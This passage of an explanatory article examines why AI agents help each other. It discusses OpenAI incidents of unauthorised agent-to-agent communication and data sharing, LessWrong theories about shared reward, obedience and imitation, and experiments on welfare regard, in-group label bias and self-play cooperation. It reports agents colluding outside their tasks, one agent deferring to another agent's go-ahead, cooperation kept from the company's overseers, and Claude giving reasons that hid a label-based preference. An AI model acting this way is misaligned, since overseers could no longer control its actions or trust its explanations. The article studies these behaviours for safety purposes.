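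| Reciprocity | Agents that have helped, or might help later | It falls when others take and never give |
| Shared reward | Any agent whose success adds to the group's | It rises with the group's gain compared with the helper's loss |
| Obedience | Whoever gives instructions | It rises when a request reads like an order, and few agents help unasked |
| Imitation of people | Whoever people would help in a similar place | It depends on how closely the setting resembles a human one |

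In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it believes the unauthorised collaboration in the July case began "due to generalization from multi-agent training". OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that in this training, a model can launch a small number of subagents, delegate parts of its task to them and exchange information with them through an official tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool found other ways to collaborate during training, and training then reinforced this behaviour. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

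OpenAI has called the wiki incident a similar case of misalignment, so the same explanation may apply. But it doesn't identify which part of the training mattered, and contributors to LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, have proposed different answers.

Some suspect that OpenAI rewarded agents for their group's total score. This would have happened during reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. Suppose that each of five agents has a 40 per cent chance of solving its task, and that one can abandon its own attempt to do research that raises the other four agents' chances by 15 percentage points each. The group's expected number of successes changes by

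4 × 0.15 − 0.40 = +0.20

Training discourages the sacrifice if each agent is scored alone, because the helper loses 0.40, but encourages it if all five receive the total, because the helper then gains 0.20. The recipients never have to repay anything, and a model that learned to help this way might keep doing so in a task where it is scored alone. However, OpenAI's two accounts do not mention a shared reward, so this explanation is a guess.

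The obedience explanation requires only that a model learned to do what an orchestrator wants. Anderson writes that OpenAI thinks subagent training played an important role in agents' deference to other agents. In July, one agent had doubts about an action outside its task but dropped them when another agent told it to go ahead. Others refused to take part, so agents did not always defer. Obedience fits the wiki less well, because many agents could read a post there without receiving an order. It could explain why an agent answered a request, but it hardly explains why an agent left an answer that nobody had asked for.

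Comparing companies would help identify the cause. Anderson notes that, according to the UK AI Security Institute, instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across test runs that were meant to be separate. If Anthropic also trains its models as subagents, this supports OpenAI's explanation. If not, the cause is more likely to be something both companies' models share, such as their human training text.

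That text contains many examples of people answering strangers' questions online and of students passing notes in exams. In *Liquid intelligence*, a LessWrong contributor objects that agents with a general concern for others should also have cared about the people running the company, but the agents didn't extend their cooperation to those people. This is a good objection to the idea that the agents were simply kind, but a weaker one to the idea that they were imitating the text, because students who share answers don't usually tell the examiner.

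### Was the sacrifice selfish after all?

Christopher King argued on LessWrong in August 2026, in *Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational*, that even agents that care only about their own scores could have reason to take such risks. Suppose that 100 agents draw lots, that the loser gives up a score worth 1, and that what it learns raises every other agent's expected score by 0.05. Before the draw, each agent can expect to gain

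0.99 × 0.05 − 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.04

A selfish agent would therefore agree to the lottery. But an agent that loses the draw would do better to back out, so the argument works only if agents keep to what they would have agreed to in advance. King first suggested that reinforcement learning would favour such commitments. Another contributor replied that many known forms of it produce agents that consider only what their next choice will cause. King accepted the point and now finds the sacrifices "a bit mysterious".

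A simpler suggestion in the same discussion is that the agents believed they had already failed, so they had nothing to lose by helping others. This would make the July case much weaker evidence of altruism, but it does not explain why the agents used their remaining time to help instead of stopping.

The discussion also produced a test in which an experimenter tells the agents that a die will be rolled. If it shows one to five, they will receive a favour, provided the experimenter predicts that they would have returned one on a six. The die then shows a six, so the agents can gain nothing more. If they do the favour anyway, they may be keeping a commitment of the kind King described, or they may just be doing what the experimenter asked. To distinguish the two, the test would need a second group that receives the request without the promise.

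### Five models with something to give

The wiki and the July case have no control groups. Cassel and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with five models (Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). They measured welfare regard, which they define as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm another for the other's own sake. The definition does not require that language models have welfare, which remains contested. The experiment cannot show a model's motive, so the results concern behaviour that looks like regard.

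Each model worked on a realistic task with access to files and a command line, and met another agent it could help. The table describes four of the seven settings.

| Setting | What the model could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Comfort a subagent after a reviewer insulted its work, or report the reviewer | Claude comforted most often, and no model reported the reviewer in more than 10% of trials |
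| Coworker | Give up places in a computing queue that it needed to meet its own deadline | Grok gave most often, though the models differed by only 17 points |
| Peer | Comfort or help an agent that was stuck on a mathematical proof | Kimi comforted most often, and Gemini offered practical help most often (29%) |
| Researcher | Protect a model that it had to run a distressing experiment on | Claude did most, and Gemini almost nothing |

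Two other settings involved sharing with a coworker, and in the last one the model monitored a hostile conversation between two agents. Claude showed regard 38 per cent of the time on average across all the settings, and the other models 27 to 32 per cent. The three researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, so it would be useful for outside researchers to try to replicate Claude's lead. The ranking also depends on what one counts, because Claude mostly offered kind words and GPT-5.5 mostly material help, and Claude came first in only three of the seven settings.

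The models' responsibilities seem to have mattered more than any debt. Across Claude, Gemini and GPT, models comforted a subagent they managed in 43 per cent of trials, but supported a struggling peer in only 14 per cent. In one coworker setting, Claude gave almost every time when its prompt made it responsible for allocating capacity among all the agents, but almost never when it was responsible for its own service. This fits the idea that agents help because their assigned role calls for it.

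### Cost, distress and size

Cassel and colleagues then varied the circumstances for Claude alone. In one test, they told it that stepping into a hostile conversation would leave between 0 and 200 other conversations unreviewed. Claude always stepped in when the number was below three, and did so less often as the number rose. These figures cover only the three conversations, out of six, in which the number made a difference. Stepping in also deprived the agents in the unreviewed conversations, not Claude, so the results are better evidence that Claude weighs one agent's needs against others' than that it is willing to give something up.

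In the experiment on distress, helping did require a sacrifice, because Claude had to abandon its own task to help a peer. The peer's message came in five versions. Claude kept working when the peer expressed no distress or a moderate amount, but nearly always helped when the peer wrote that it was completely stuck and felt it was failing. The peer's record and its ability to repay were the same in every version, so reciprocity does not explain the difference. A person might also be more willing to help a stranger in greater need, and a model could have learned that from human writing.

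To test the effect of model size, the researchers asked Claude to build experiments on 66 open models. Each prompt identified the model only by name, which often includes its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). Claude expressed more concern for larger models, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean that concern always rose with size. It was also more likely to refuse or add protections when the model was larger (0.81). When asked to make a false promise to a very small model, Claude reasoned that this "isn't a meaningful ethical issue".

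Claude favoured larger models, seemingly because it took size as a sign of how much a model's treatment might matter. Their potential usefulness as partners does not seem to explain the preference. Once the researchers accounted for size, neither a model's test score nor Claude's own estimate of that score helped predict which models Claude favoured. The subjects of the experiment also had little opportunity to repay Claude.

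### A label was enough

Claude showed regard for other Claude models 48 per cent of the time and for other companies' models 36 per cent. The preference appeared in five of the seven settings, although the gap in the monitoring setting disappeared when the researchers repeated that test. Gemini also favoured its own family, mainly as a manager and a peer. Grok treated other Grok models worse than it treated other companies' models.

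These differences could arise because models from the same family behave alike and so work together more smoothly. To test this, Cassel and colleagues gave some agents false labels in a setting where Claude could share resources with a coworker. Claude shared 51 per cent of the time when GPT-5.5 was labelled Opus 4.8, but only 15 per cent of the time when Opus 4.8 was labelled GPT-5.5. The label had a significant effect and the actual model did not, even though the models behaved differently and GPT-5.5 asked for resources less often.

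Claude rarely gave the label as its reason. In this setting, it usually said that giving to an apparent Claude model was efficient, and that it refused an apparent stranger because it needed to focus on its own task. Yet it rated the abilities of the two models about equally. In a wider sample of 510 transcripts with Claude on both sides, Claude acknowledged being influenced by the other agent's identity in about 10 per cent, denied it in about 3 per cent, and did not mention identity in 71 per cent. The researchers could read only summaries of Claude's reasoning, so it may have considered identity more often than they show.

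### Playing against oneself

A preference for one's own model could also be calculated. If a copy can be expected to make the same choice, cooperating with it is safer than cooperating with a stranger. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether models act on this in a 20-round public goods game. In each round, both players received 10 points and decided how many to contribute. With C for a player's own contribution and T for the total, each player earned

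(10 − C) + 1.6 × T / 2

A player who contributes all 10 points gets 8 of them back, a cost of 2, and gives the other player 8. Let r be how much more likely the other player is to contribute if this one does. Contributing then pays when

r × 8 > 2, or r > 1/4

This is again c/b. With a stranger who decides independently, r is 0, so a selfish player should contribute nothing. With a perfect copy, r is 1, and both players earn 16 by contributing everything or 10 by keeping everything, so even a selfish player should contribute.

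Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3 235B. In some games, they told each model that it was playing another AI agent. In others, they told it, falsely, that its opponent was the same model. They also instructed the models to favour the collective good, instructed them to favour their own payoff, or gave neither instruction. They ran every combination 100 times, then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts, without asking for reasons and without reminding the models each round whom they were playing. For games in which both players had the same instruction, the table gives the change in average contribution, in points, when models were told they were playing the same model rather than another AI agent.

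| Model | First version: collective | First version: neutral | First version: selfish | Second version: collective | Second version: neutral | Second version: selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

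In the first version, selfish models gave more to a supposed copy, consistent with the calculation. But models told to favour the collective good gave less, which neither the calculation nor a fondness for one's own kind explains. They may have treated an opponent as capable as themselves with suspicion. The effects mostly shrank in the second version, and the selfish models' result reversed for Llama and Qwen. Several things changed between the versions, so it is unclear which was responsible.

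The first round best isolates any effect of identity, because no player has yet seen what the other does. In the first version, all the models except Llama showed first-round gaps of 2 to 3 points, which reciprocity cannot explain. Reciprocity might contribute to gaps in later rounds, because both players' prompts had changed and each was also responding to the other's altered play.

In a third experiment, four real copies of a model played together. When told that the other players were copies of itself, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more with the collective instruction, the opposite of its earlier behaviour. Qwen contributed up to 2.5 points more with the selfish instruction, and GPT-4o showed no significant change. Overall, telling a model that it faces itself often changes how it plays but doesn't reliably make it more cooperative.

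*Liquid intelligence* cites this study, together with a small rerun on GPT Sol, as evidence against the idea that the July agents cooperated because they were copies. The results are too mixed to settle the question. The post also says the study found much more cooperation between supposed copies, which would support the idea the post rejects. It proposes instead that agents lack a firm boundary between themselves and others, so an agent that reads another's text may continue the work as if it were its own. If so, the agents on the wiki were not repaying favours or favouring relatives.

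### Kin or partner?

None of this evidence shows that the agents reciprocated. Most of the effects Cassel and colleagues found depended on the recipient's label, need or size, or on the helper's role, and they leave reciprocity and reputation for longer experiments. Claude's response to labels is closer to favouring kin than to reciprocity. On the wiki, an account name that referred to OpenAI could have worked as a similar label. The published data could show whether requests under such names received more answers, but the names weren't assigned at random, so any difference could have other causes.

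A gene for helping relatives can spread because the relatives who survive carry it too, but one participant in the discussion of King's post pointed out that reinforcement learning strengthens what a model did in the run that earned the reward. If an agent posts an answer and a copy of that agent scores higher as a result, training strengthens the copy's decision to read the answer, not the first agent's decision to post it. Sharing weights is therefore not enough to favour help between copies. The helper's own run must also be rewarded, through a team score or because the helper got an answer in return.

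An experiment could separate kinship from reciprocity by varying them independently. Each agent would work on its own timed questions, could use a shared board, and would lose working time whenever it answered another agent. It would first ask a partner for help. The experimenter would randomly assign whether the partner helped or refused, and whether the partner carried the agent's own model name or that of another company's model. In a final round that nobody else could see, the partner would ask the agent for help.

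The two critical cases are a partner with the agent's own label that refused to help, and a partner with a different label that helped. An agent that favours kin would help the first partner more, while one that reciprocates would help the second more. If the labels matter as much as they did when Claude shared resources, about 25 runs of each case would probably be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a gap as small as Claude's average preference, 48 against 36 per cent, would take about 260 runs of each.

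This experiment would not show whether a shared reward in training had produced the behaviour. To find out, a developer would have to train two versions of one model on the same group tasks, scoring one version's agents individually and the other's as a team, and then run the experiment on both. A third version, trained only to follow an orchestrator, would test whether obedience could explain the behaviour. If that version helped whichever partner gave the firmest instructions, neither the label nor the earlier favour would explain its choice.
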